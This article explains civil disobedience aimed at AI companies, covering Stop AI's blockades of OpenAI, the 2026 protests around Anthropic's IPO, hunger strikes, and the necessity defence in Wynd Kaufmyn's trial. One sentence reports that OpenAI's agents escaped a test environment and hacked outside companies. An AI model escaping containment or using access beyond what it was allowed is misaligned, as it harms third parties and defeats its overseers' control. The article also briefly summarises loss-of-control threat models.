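# Civil disobedience against AI companies: blockades, trespass and hunger strikes

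## What is civil disobedience, and why is it aimed at AI companies?

Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and principled lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. Since 2024, small groups of protesters, mostly in San Francisco, have used it against frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. They have blocked office entrances, chained themselves to doors and gone to court for it. They believe that these companies are racing to build machines that could kill everyone, and that too little time remains to rely on lawful campaigning alone.

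On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's headquarters. Some of them blocked the front doors, and police handcuffed at least four, as Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). The protesters had much the same complaint, but only those blocking the doors were committing civil disobedience.

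### Lawbreaking with a message

The American writer Henry David Thoreau refused for years to pay a state tax, in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico, and was jailed for it in 1846. His essay on the refusal got the title "Civil Disobedience" only in 1866, four years after his death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. By "civil" Thoreau meant the relation between citizens and their government. Most people who use the phrase today also take it to imply civility, a kind of self-restraint. The philosopher Hugo Bedau thought this pun essential, as Adams recalls in *Uncivil Disobedience*, and standard definitions accordingly exclude violence.

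Definitions of civil disobedience differ in what they require. Most philosophers start from John Rawls's, which requires the act to be public, nonviolent and conscientious. In the broad sense, protesters must break a law deliberately and openly because they sincerely believe that some law, policy or practice is unjust. That belief need not be correct, so a sit-in at OpenAI can count as civil disobedience even if AI never kills anyone, though whether AI will kill people may well affect whether the sit-in is justified.

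Civil disobedience is not itself a crime in democracies, so prosecutors charge protesters with whatever offence the act involved, such as trespass or disturbing the peace. International human rights standards offer some protection, though they do not make the trespass lawful. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) notes that nonviolent disobedience can fall under the right of peaceful assembly even when it breaks a country's law.

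Civil disobedience is easy to confuse with other kinds of protest, such as lawful protest and conscientious refusal. Lawful protest can be just as sincere and carry the same message without breaking any law, though if police declare an assembly unlawful and order the crowd to leave, a marcher who stays breaks the law. Conscientious refusal means declining to do what a law or an order demands because one thinks it wrong, often with no wish to change the rule for anybody else. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse to salute the flag, for example, do not campaign to abolish the salute. The closest equivalent in the AI industry is probably an employee who resigns, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, but no law obliged Coxon to stay.

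Sabotage has a different purpose from civil disobedience. Activists who drive spikes into trees mainly want to keep loggers from felling them, and they usually work in secret, so any message is secondary. A few philosophers argue that violence against people can be compatible with civil disobedience, but the groups that blockade AI companies reject it. Stop AI, the group behind most of the blockades, promises in its published proposal never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

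### Direct and indirect disobedience

Philosophers such as Bedau call disobedience direct when protesters break the law they object to, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up a bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama. Disobedience is indirect when protesters break a law they don't object to in order to protest something else, as anti-war protesters did when they occupied government buildings. Suber (1999), in *Civil Disobedience*, names trespass and traffic laws as typical of the laws broken in indirect disobedience.

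Blocking an AI company's door is indirect civil disobedience, because the protesters break trespass law without thinking it unjust or wanting it repealed. They could not easily protest by direct disobedience. They object that no law forbids building superintelligence, and no law orders anyone to build it, so they have no relevant law to break. Other movements have met the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, for example, that Black Lives Matter activists cannot directly disobey police brutality.

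Abe Fortas, who sat on the US Supreme Court in the 1960s, rejected all indirect disobedience and held that only people directly involved in an injustice should protest against it. AI protesters can reply, unusually, that everyone alive is involved if they are right about extinction. A milder objection is that indirect acts are harder to interpret. A Black passenger in a seat reserved for whites did not need a placard to explain the protest, but a person sitting in an office doorway might be protesting about rents. Most scholars accept indirect disobedience anyway, because many policies cannot be disobeyed directly. One legal disadvantage is that a protester cannot use a trespass charge to test the constitutionality of a law that is not at issue in the case.

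Direct action means trying to stop or hinder an activity, not only arguing against it. It is different from direct disobedience, so a blockade can be both indirect disobedience and direct action. Stop AI wants blockades to be both. In its proposal, it presents protest as a way to tell the public what the companies are doing, but also argues that a small group could "very easily stop" the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The second hope looks optimistic. A company's models train in data centres that keep running when protesters block an office, so an office blockade is likely to matter far more for the publicity it brings than for the work it delays.

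### The belief behind the protests

The protesters' argument starts with the companies' goals. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. The protesters expect it to follow soon after AGI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Once AI does this better than the best human researchers, each generation can speed up the next.

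The fear is that people would then lose control. Developers would have to give a superintelligence goals that match human values, a problem that researchers call alignment, and they do not yet know how to do this reliably. Morgan (2026), in the magazine UnHerd, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and might eliminate human beings in the process. The harm would come from great capability and a badly chosen goal, not from malice, and if the system can outplan its makers, they may be unable to switch it off.

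Even the people who fear this outcome disagree about how likely it is. The campaign around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says on its *March to Stop Superintelligence* page that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. In October 2024 Stop AI put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent, arguing that no experiment can prove an AGI will stay safe for ever. That is a poor argument for the number, because no experiment can prove that of anything, and a lack of proof does not make disaster nearly certain. The lack of proof better supports caution, since the burden of proof should lie with the builder when a mistake would kill everyone. This argument requires only a real chance of catastrophe, which many people inside the companies concede.

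In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* lists the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the signatories. The heads of Anthropic and DeepMind also signed. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports blunter warnings from insiders. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The same week, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for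 much longer.

AI companies say they do not simply stop because a firm that slows down alone hands the lead to a rival who may be less careful. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international means of slowing AI development. The same month, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the petition's signatories. But The Decoder noted that the petition asked only for the ability to slow development if the need arose, not for a pause, so protesters who want the companies to stop now cannot claim the signatories as allies on that point.

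Many people reject the protesters' worry about AI or their proposed remedy. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissing his opponents' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because China would not join one. Other critics suspect that incumbents talk of danger to win rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky questioned the companies' sincerity by remarking that they could just stop, which is more or less what the protesters blocking their doors want.

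This testimony shows that the protesters did not invent the fear, though it does not settle how large the risk is. Company leaders know the technology well, but they also gain when people think it is powerful, and signing a statement about a risk is not the same as estimating its size.

### Three groups and their demands

According to Morgan, Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and shared an interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. The group wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses nonviolent direct action to press for it.

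PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide pause by treaty and keeps to lawful protest. Its code of conduct commits everyone at its demonstrations to nonviolence and to obeying the law.

Stop the AI Race organises marches for a conditional pause. Before the march on 21 March 2026, its organiser Trazzi wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) that the marchers would ask chief executives whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same.

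The written demands of Stop AI and PauseAI are more similar than the groups' names suggest. Both set the limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and both use a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as one measure of that limit. PauseAI (2024) would ban the training of more powerful general models until their safety can be guaranteed, under an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. It accepts that the ban should be permanent if the safety problem can't be solved. Stop AI would destroy existing models and eventually lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup> operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds, so the ban would cover almost every neural network in use.

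Stop the AI Race asks for much less, and it asks companies rather than governments. It wants each company to promise to stop if its rivals do too, which answers the excuse that competition prevents any one firm from stopping. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the group's July march, stressed that the marchers were not calling for a ban on language models. By then Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, but that call did not amount to a promise to pause.

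### From the march to the chained door

The acts open to these groups can be roughly ordered from least to most disruptive. An early advocate's essay, *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, starts with pickets and mass marches, then moves to slow marches, roadblocks, the occupation of offices and vandalism for show. It took most of these tactics from the British climate movement.

The mildest form of protest is a march held with the authorities' permission, which is legal even if it holds up traffic. By PauseAI's own count (2026), more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) shows hundreds marching from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco that July.

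Next is the sit-in, where civil disobedience begins. Protesters sit or stand in an entrance and refuse to move, so staff have to find another way in or wait for the police. Protesters who chain themselves in place are harder to remove. Levy reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) that three Stop AI members chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office to keep employees from getting to work. Protesters who use chains show a much clearer intention to obstruct than those who only stand in the way, though they still act openly and injure no one.

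Property damage is a more serious step than chaining a door shut. In the summer of 2025, two activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion sprayed chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York offices. This is a borderline case because chalk washes off. Scholars disagree about more lasting damage. Some count all damage to property as violence, while others accept minor damage as civil disobedience if it has a clear link to the message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Secret sabotage and attacks on people are more extreme still, and most accounts would not call them civil.

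A hunger strike doesn't fit on this ladder, which ranks acts by how much they obstruct others and how far they depart from the law. A person who sits on a public pavement and refuses food endangers their own health but usually obstructs nobody and breaks no law. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic in September 2025, while Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind in London. On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic, as Pho reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). Callender had offered to stop if any one of eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

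## What happened in the blockades and sit-ins?

Protesters obstructed the premises of an AI company, or of the stock exchange listing one, at least eight times between September 2024 and November 2026. Stop AI carried out the first four obstructions, all at OpenAI in San Francisco. From August 2026, climate and anti-corporate groups used the same tactic in Washington and New York, mostly for reasons other than the risk of human extinction.

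### A road and a gate, autumn 2024

On 12 September 2024 Stop AI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. Stop AI gave these dates in a notice inviting supporters to the founders' trial. The dates are probably reliable, since the group was telling people which acts the pair were being tried for.

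When protesters moved from the road to the gate, their blockades mainly affected people with business at the company, rather than passing drivers, most of whom had nothing to do with AI.

Stop AI announced the date and hour of the October sit-in beforehand and said it expected police to arrest its members. They planned to return to the gate after each release until a court kept them in custody. Repetition mattered because a company can easily put up with one blocked afternoon but might find daily blockades expensive. The group never came close to blockading daily. The three blockades it listed were 12 and then 27 days apart, and the next well-documented one came four months later.

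Stop AI also held lawful protests between its blockades. Before a demonstration outside OpenAI on 10 January 2025, it promised not to block a road or an entrance and wrote, "We just plan to hold signs." As at the blockades, it demanded that OpenAI shut down.

### The chained doors, 22 February 2025

The best-documented blockade took place on a Saturday afternoon at OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district. Several reporters watched it, and prosecutors later presented evidence about it to a jury.

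Stop AI had invited people to a "legal protest" between two and four o'clock. Before the event, the group also said that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The two statements could both be true if the invitation was for the rally and only a smaller group within it planned to sit down. But someone who had read only the invitation would not have expected a blockade.

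About 35 people came, according to *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, a report from the scene in the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress. Stop AI's event page lists 75, but that is probably the number who signed up online.

The protesters wanted the US government to close OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence. They also wanted the FBI to investigate the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. In a New York Times article in October 2024, Balaji had accused the company of breaking copyright law, and he died the next month. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which Balaji's parents dispute. Kirchner told the student newspaper only that foul play was possible, but the invitation said that someone had killed Balaji, which went well beyond the evidence. The demand for an investigation also made the blockade harder to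 interpret, because protesters chanted about dead whistleblowers as they locked the doors, and a passer-by could reasonably have thought the protest was about a suspicious death.

Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors and invited others to join what he called an act of civil disobedience. Reichstadter then chained the front doors shut, according to a reporter's eyewitness account in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Five people placed themselves in front of the entrance.

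OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the group that it was on private property and could keep protesting if it moved a few feet to the public pavement. When the protesters refused, police warned them they faced misdemeanour trespass charges, arrested three of the five one by one, and cut the lock and chains from the doors. On the way to the police van, one of the three, Derek Allen, told onlookers that they could all do the same.

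The most awkward fact for the protesters is that they were offered the pavement, where they could have held the same signs and shouted the same slogans to the same audience without breaking the law. They would have lost only the obstruction and the arrests. The obstruction achieved little, because OpenAI's offices were closed on Saturdays. The arrests mattered more, and the defendants later told KQED that they were taking their charges to court to draw attention to the danger, not to prove their innocence. A critic could say that they broke the law for publicity. They could answer that accepting arrest shows how seriously they take their own warning in a way that holding signs on a pavement does not.

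OpenAI did not comment publicly on the protest at the time or respond to KQED's questions about it that December. The only company response these accounts mention is its call to the police.

The District Attorney and the reporters who were there agree that the protesters chained the doors shut in February 2025 and sat in front of them. Levy, reporting in November 2025, instead dated the chaining to the previous year and wrote that three members had chained themselves to the doors. People chained to doors are harder to remove than people sitting in front of them, because police have to cut them free.

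Reports also differ on who faced charges. The three people arrested at the doors were probably Allen, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, since each was in police custody that day according to at least one report. By December, however, KQED listed the defendants awaiting trial as Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Kirchner. Kirchner's charges most likely came from the 2024 blockades, which the same report mentions. Kaufmyn's case over the February blockade is the only one known to have reached a jury, which convicted her in 2026.

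### Reichstadter's return, December 2025

After the earlier arrests, a judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On Wednesday 3 December 2025 he announced on X that he would keep protesting there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters. KQED reported that he was still in the county jail on Friday, held without bond. His trial had been due to start that day, but the court had postponed it to late January.

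*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) also dates Reichstadter's jailing to early December. Some people place the arrest in November, perhaps because so much else happened to the group that month. On 21 November Kirchner, who had just left Stop AI, missed a court hearing, and OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities attributed to him.

The court treated this act more severely than the blockade. Police had cited the people at the doors in February, but Reichstadter went to jail at once in December. KQED's report does not describe him as blocking anything. A stay-away order makes it an offence merely to be present, so a protester who returns can be taken into custody for being in a place that is open to everyone else.

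It is unclear whether Reichstadter was still acting for Stop AI. In April 2026 the group wrote that it had removed both founders during 2025, as Goldman reported. But when Kaufmyn went on trial that year, Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described him as currently affiliated with the group. He and the group continued to appear at the same protests.

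### A lobby in Washington, 10 August 2026

A different group with a different complaint held the next sit-in. On a Monday afternoon, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unrolled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying their senators, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

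The protesters stayed in the lobby for two hours. Police then entered and arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, the offence named in the police department's incident report. Officers divided them among three police stations. The lobby served the whole building, so the protest may have inconvenienced other tenants as well as OpenAI.

The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the sit-in with QuitGPT, a campaign against AI companies. It was one of a series of actions that called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech" in more than 20 states that August. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said her generation could not count on jobs after college, clean drinking water or any power in politics while technology companies kept buying elections. Her statement did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

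The students objected to OpenAI's influence over politicians, and the company's lobbyists worked upstairs, so the office suited their protest much better than a research office would have. Stop AI's blockades were aimed at the development of AGI, but blockading an office cannot disrupt most of that work.

### Anthropic's listing, November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Protesters responded with three acts of obstruction in 11 days, two in New York and one in San Francisco.

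The first was on 9 November in the lobby of Anthropic's New York office. About a dozen members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit went in with a banner that read "Block the IPO", and another dozen or two protested outside, as the photographer Pak recorded in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (2026). After about 15 minutes, perhaps two dozen police officers arrived and told the protesters through a megaphone to leave or face arrest. Five chose to stay. They sat down once officers had ushered the others out, and police arrested them.

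Pak saw a few people, probably Anthropic employees, push angrily past the protesters, while others by the lifts smiled and took pictures. People could still get through, which suggests that the group occupied the lobby without blocking it completely.

On the morning of 19 November, several dozen people rallied outside the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives were attending the opening bell. After the rally, four of the protesters sat down at the entrance and police arrested them, according to Pak's *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (2026). Wilkins's *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (2026) instead reports that at least four protesters rushed to block the door. Pak's account deserves more weight here because he photographed the scene. The sit-in is unlikely to have delayed the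 listing, since Pak had posted video of the arrests by 10:42 a.m. and Anthropic's shares were not due to start trading until midday.

The speakers at Nasdaq talked mainly about money, work and war. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said that Anthropic posed a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). Many pension funds hold index funds, which buy the shares of large listed companies more or less automatically. If AI shares turn out to be a bubble, teachers and firefighters lose money on a company they never chose to invest in. Stop Funding Billionaires, one of the groups involved, added that insiders could sell before slower-moving index funds could react. The same savers would gain if the shares rose, though they would still have had no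 say in taking the risk.

Other speakers objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI, to the environmental harm from data centres and to AI companies' work with governments. One of the people arrested, whom the organisers did not name, accused Anthropic of profiting from the actions of the US military and immigration authorities. According to earlier reports, the US military used Anthropic's model, Claude, in its war against Iran.

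The risk of losing control of AI did get some attention in New York. Bryce Rogers, of a group called Resisting Automated Disempowerment, complained that the IPO was going ahead while the public knew too little about the dangers of Anthropic's technology. The organisers' statement after the arrests demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble burst. Stop AI could endorse the freeze, though the organisers mostly wanted it for other reasons.

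The fear of extinction was much more prominent at the San Francisco demonstration later that day. Protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd. Some of the crowd also worried about an AI bubble, so the two cities' complaints overlapped.

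By 2:30 p.m., most of the crowd had gone home, and Pho saw at least four people, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the front doors to the lobby. As the remaining demonstrators chanted, officers dragged one protester away and then formed a wall in front of the doors. The police let Stop AI's supporters keep pacing around the building with signs. Police lieutenant Mark Moreno said the four would receive a ticket and a court date and then be released.

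The protesters got some of their best material from Anthropic's own documents. Pho noted that the company had warned investors in its listing papers that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. On its website, the company said recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Companies that go public have to disclose risks, so the warning to investors is not an admission of guilt. But because Anthropic had already acknowledged that the danger was possible, the protesters only had to persuade it that this was a reason to stop.

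### Few people, short delays

All these acts were small. About 30 arrests were reported from February 2025 to November 2026. Of these, 13 came from the single afternoon in Washington, and another three were Reichstadter's. Most people at these events took part only in lawful protest. At the largest demonstration, more than 100 people came to Anthropic's headquarters and only about four were arrested.

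The obstructions were short. The longest with a reported duration lasted two hours, and in the New York lobby police arrived within about 15 minutes. No report describes a company having to suspend its research or delay a product. Police numbers help explain this. Pak remarked that dozens of officers typically turn up to deal with four or five protesters, and so few people cannot block a door for long against that many police.

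The protesters acted in public view, but not all of them gave their names. Stop AI's members were the most open. They announced plans and spoke to reporters under their own names, and Reichstadter said publicly a day ahead that he would keep protesting where a judge had forbidden him to go. In Washington and at Nasdaq, the protesters let photographers record them and waited for the police. Waiting for arrest makes a person known to the authorities but not necessarily to the public, and the day after the Washington arrests Wilkins could not establish who the 13 were.

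No injuries to protesters, employees or police officers appear in the accounts of these acts. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, nonetheless welcomed Kaufmyn's conviction as a rejection of the idea that protesters are allowed to endanger public safety. She did not specify the danger. The most plausible danger is fire, since a chained door could trap anyone inside, and even a closed office may have a guard in it. That risk applies much more to the chained doors of February 2025 than to people sitting in a lobby, because others can step around them.

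## What have the courts decided?

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn over the chained doors at OpenAI, and she went to jail that August. She had never really disputed sitting in front of the doors. Her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, arguing that the danger from AI justified her actions. No AI protester seems to have won with that defence, and weeks before the trial California's Court of Appeal had refused it to an animal-rights activist in a similar position.

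### The necessity defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits the act but claims that it prevented a greater and imminent harm, which no lawful step could have prevented. A starving person who steals food is the classic example. No California statute creates the defence. Judges developed it as a matter of public policy, and they keep it narrow. The state's standard jury instruction, printed in NoticeRegistry's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), requires the defendant to prove six things:

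1. There was an emergency, and the defendant acted to protect someone from serious physical harm or another significant evil.
2. The defendant had no adequate lawful alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
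6. The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

If the defendant doesn't present substantial evidence for all six requirements, the judge may refuse to instruct the jury on this excuse, and the jurors must then decide the case without considering it.

The necessity pleas that California courts have allowed tend to involve people who were in trouble themselves. One was a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park when he had nowhere else to sleep. Another was a prisoner who escaped to avoid an imminent sexual attack by fellow inmates. In both cases, breaking the law solved the problem immediately. A protester who blocks a company's door is trying to prevent harm to everybody, through much less direct means.

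### People v. Hsiung

The closest recent precedent is the prosecution of Wayne Hsiung, who co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a group whose members enter farms without permission, film the animals and take away some that look sick. In 2018 Hsiung and several hundred others protested at an egg farm in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, and some of them removed hens from a barn. In 2019 activists locked themselves to equipment at a duck farm while Hsiung, who had advised them, led a vigil outside. The trial judge did not let him argue necessity, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of two counts of trespass and one of conspiracy.

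On 30 April 2026, the Court of Appeal agreed that Hsiung could not use the necessity defence, but it overturned two of his three convictions for a different reason, according to the full opinion in Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026). Short accounts of the ruling can seem to contradict each other because they report different parts of it. The law firm Duane Morris' headline, *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, covers only the defence, while NoticeRegistry lists the case as reversed.

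On necessity, the court was willing to assume that cruelty to animals could count as a significant evil. But it found no emergency, because the activists had prepared in advance. They had taken legal advice, hired a vet, trained the participants and timed both actions to coincide with an animal-rights conference. The court also doubted that Hsiung had run out of lawful options. He had reported the farms to the authorities many times but had not sworn a formal complaint, which would have obliged a magistrate to order a search.

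The appeal court reversed Hsiung's convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Both are "specific intent" crimes, so prosecutors have to prove a particular purpose as well as a deliberate act. An honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked that purpose. A law professor and a former federal prosecutor had told Hsiung that the rescues were legally justified, but the trial judge kept their views on necessity from the jury. The appeal court held that jurors should have heard this evidence and decided whether he honestly believed the advice, even though it was wrong. It sent the two counts back to the lower court and upheld his third conviction, for refusing to leave private property.

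Hsiung had expected trouble over the necessity defence, but he wrote in The Simple Heart's *What Went Wrong in the Sonoma Trial* that the real shock was losing the defence based on intent, the point he later won.

A protester in California can therefore fail to show that necessity justified a trespass and still avoid conviction on some charges if they believed in good faith that it did. A judge can refuse to instruct the jury on this defense if the defendant knew facts that made the belief wholly unreasonable.

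### Would a chained door pass the test?

Stop AI's members could meet parts of the necessity test fairly easily. They did nothing to create the danger. They also seem sincere. Kaufmyn told KQED that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. And if the danger is close to as large as they think, chaining the doors of a closed office creates a far smaller one, even with the risk of fire.

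The necessity plea is weakest on the requirement of an emergency. The court in *Hsiung* used a dictionary definition, under which an emergency is unforeseen and calls for immediate action. Stop AI had been predicting this catastrophe for months and had announced the sit-in beforehand. A catastrophe one to three years away is also far from the "immediate future" that California's cases require. The protesters can reasonably reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before the disaster itself, and Reichstadter told KQED that nobody knows how close the edge is. This is a good reason to act early, but courts generally leave early action against foreseeable dangers to legislators and reserve necessity for people who have no time to go to the legislature.

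The defendants would also struggle to show that they had no lawful alternative. Police had offered to let them protest on the pavement. They could answer that signs on pavements had not slowed OpenAI down, and in the prison-escape case the court accepted that a history of futile complaints can leave a person with no real alternative. But failing to persuade people is different from having no lawful way to persuade them. The defendants also had no equivalent of Hsiung's sworn complaint, because no law forbade what OpenAI was doing. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". That plan sounds very much like a lawful alternative. Protesters who trespassed at a nuclear missile plant also feared mass death, and they lost on this point in a 1985 California case, *In re Weller*.

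The requirement of reasonable belief is harder to meet than it looks, because it covers the need for the act as well as the danger. Warnings from leading researchers help to show that a reasonable person could fear AI, but not that a reasonable person would think it necessary to chain this particular door. The office was empty and the models were training elsewhere, so the blockade could reduce the danger only by getting attention, which can be done lawfully in many ways.

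Prosecutors could also object that necessity cannot override a choice the law has already made. Courts have refused the defence to a protester who committed crimes outside an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right, and to someone who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, which California law expressly allowed. The objection is weaker against AI protesters, because an activity can be legal without the law having decided that people have a right to it.

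### The case against Stop AI

Stop AI planned from the beginning to plead necessity. Its founders first expected to stand trial on 6 January 2025 over the 2024 blockades. Stop AI told supporters in a notice that their actions were justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. That date passed without a trial. The doors were chained in February, and by the end of the year Kaufmyn had become the founders' co-defendant.

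In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter wanted Altman to testify that he was consciously endangering humanity. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December, as Gazetteer SF later reported. When the trial began, Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to issue it again.

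The subpoena made national news, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend Stop AI's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial began. Altman's testimony would have had limited value as evidence. He had already said publicly that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Hearing him repeat this under oath might have helped jurors see the fear as reasonable, but it would not have shown that a long-term danger was an emergency or that the protesters had no lawful alternatives.

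The San Francisco District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury had found her guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last conviction was for sitting in front of a door, and no account of that afternoon describes a riot in the ordinary sense.

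The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. Each day in custody earns two days' credit, so she expected to serve about seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

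Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly. Mishaan probably meant the charge of interfering with a business, which is separate from the trespass charge. If so, the trespass conviction and two others still stand. Reports in August still listed interference among her offences, but they may have copied the District Attorney's list, which predates the sentence. Even if Mishaan's account is right, the dismissal does not create a constitutional right to chain a company's doors.

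Kaufmyn, then 69, began her jail term on Friday 14 August. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. It is safer to call her the first sentenced to jail, since Reichstadter had already been held in the same county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking his stay-away order. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn said from jail that AI might kill everyone, but she also talked about surveillance, lost jobs and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Those harms are easier to call immediate than extinction, but it is just as hard to see how a locked door in San Francisco would prevent them.

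Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, presented a human rights group's condemnation of the sentence and urged the authorities not to punish peaceful protest disproportionately. The jury, however, convicted Kaufmyn for what she did at the door, not for her opinions. The stay-away order looks more troubling for free speech than the week in jail because, depending on how the 20 yards are measured, it could keep her off a public pavement where anyone else may hold a sign. Mishaan said the defence would challenge the order.

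Neither of Stop AI's founders appears to have stood trial with her. Evangelista had issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest for missing a hearing in November 2025. In June 2026 Stop AI's members still had not seen him, and Kaufmyn begged him on the livestream of her press conference to get in touch. His case has presumably stalled. Reichstadter was free by then, but it is unclear how his charges ended. His arrest at Anthropic in November 2026 came from a separate protest.

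### Did the jury consider necessity?

It is unclear whether Kaufmyn's jury was allowed to consider the necessity defence. The judge had not ruled on it when the trial began. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Taken literally, this means jurors weighed the defence and rejected it. But a journalist might easily describe a guilty verdict this way even if the judge had told the jury to ignore the defence.

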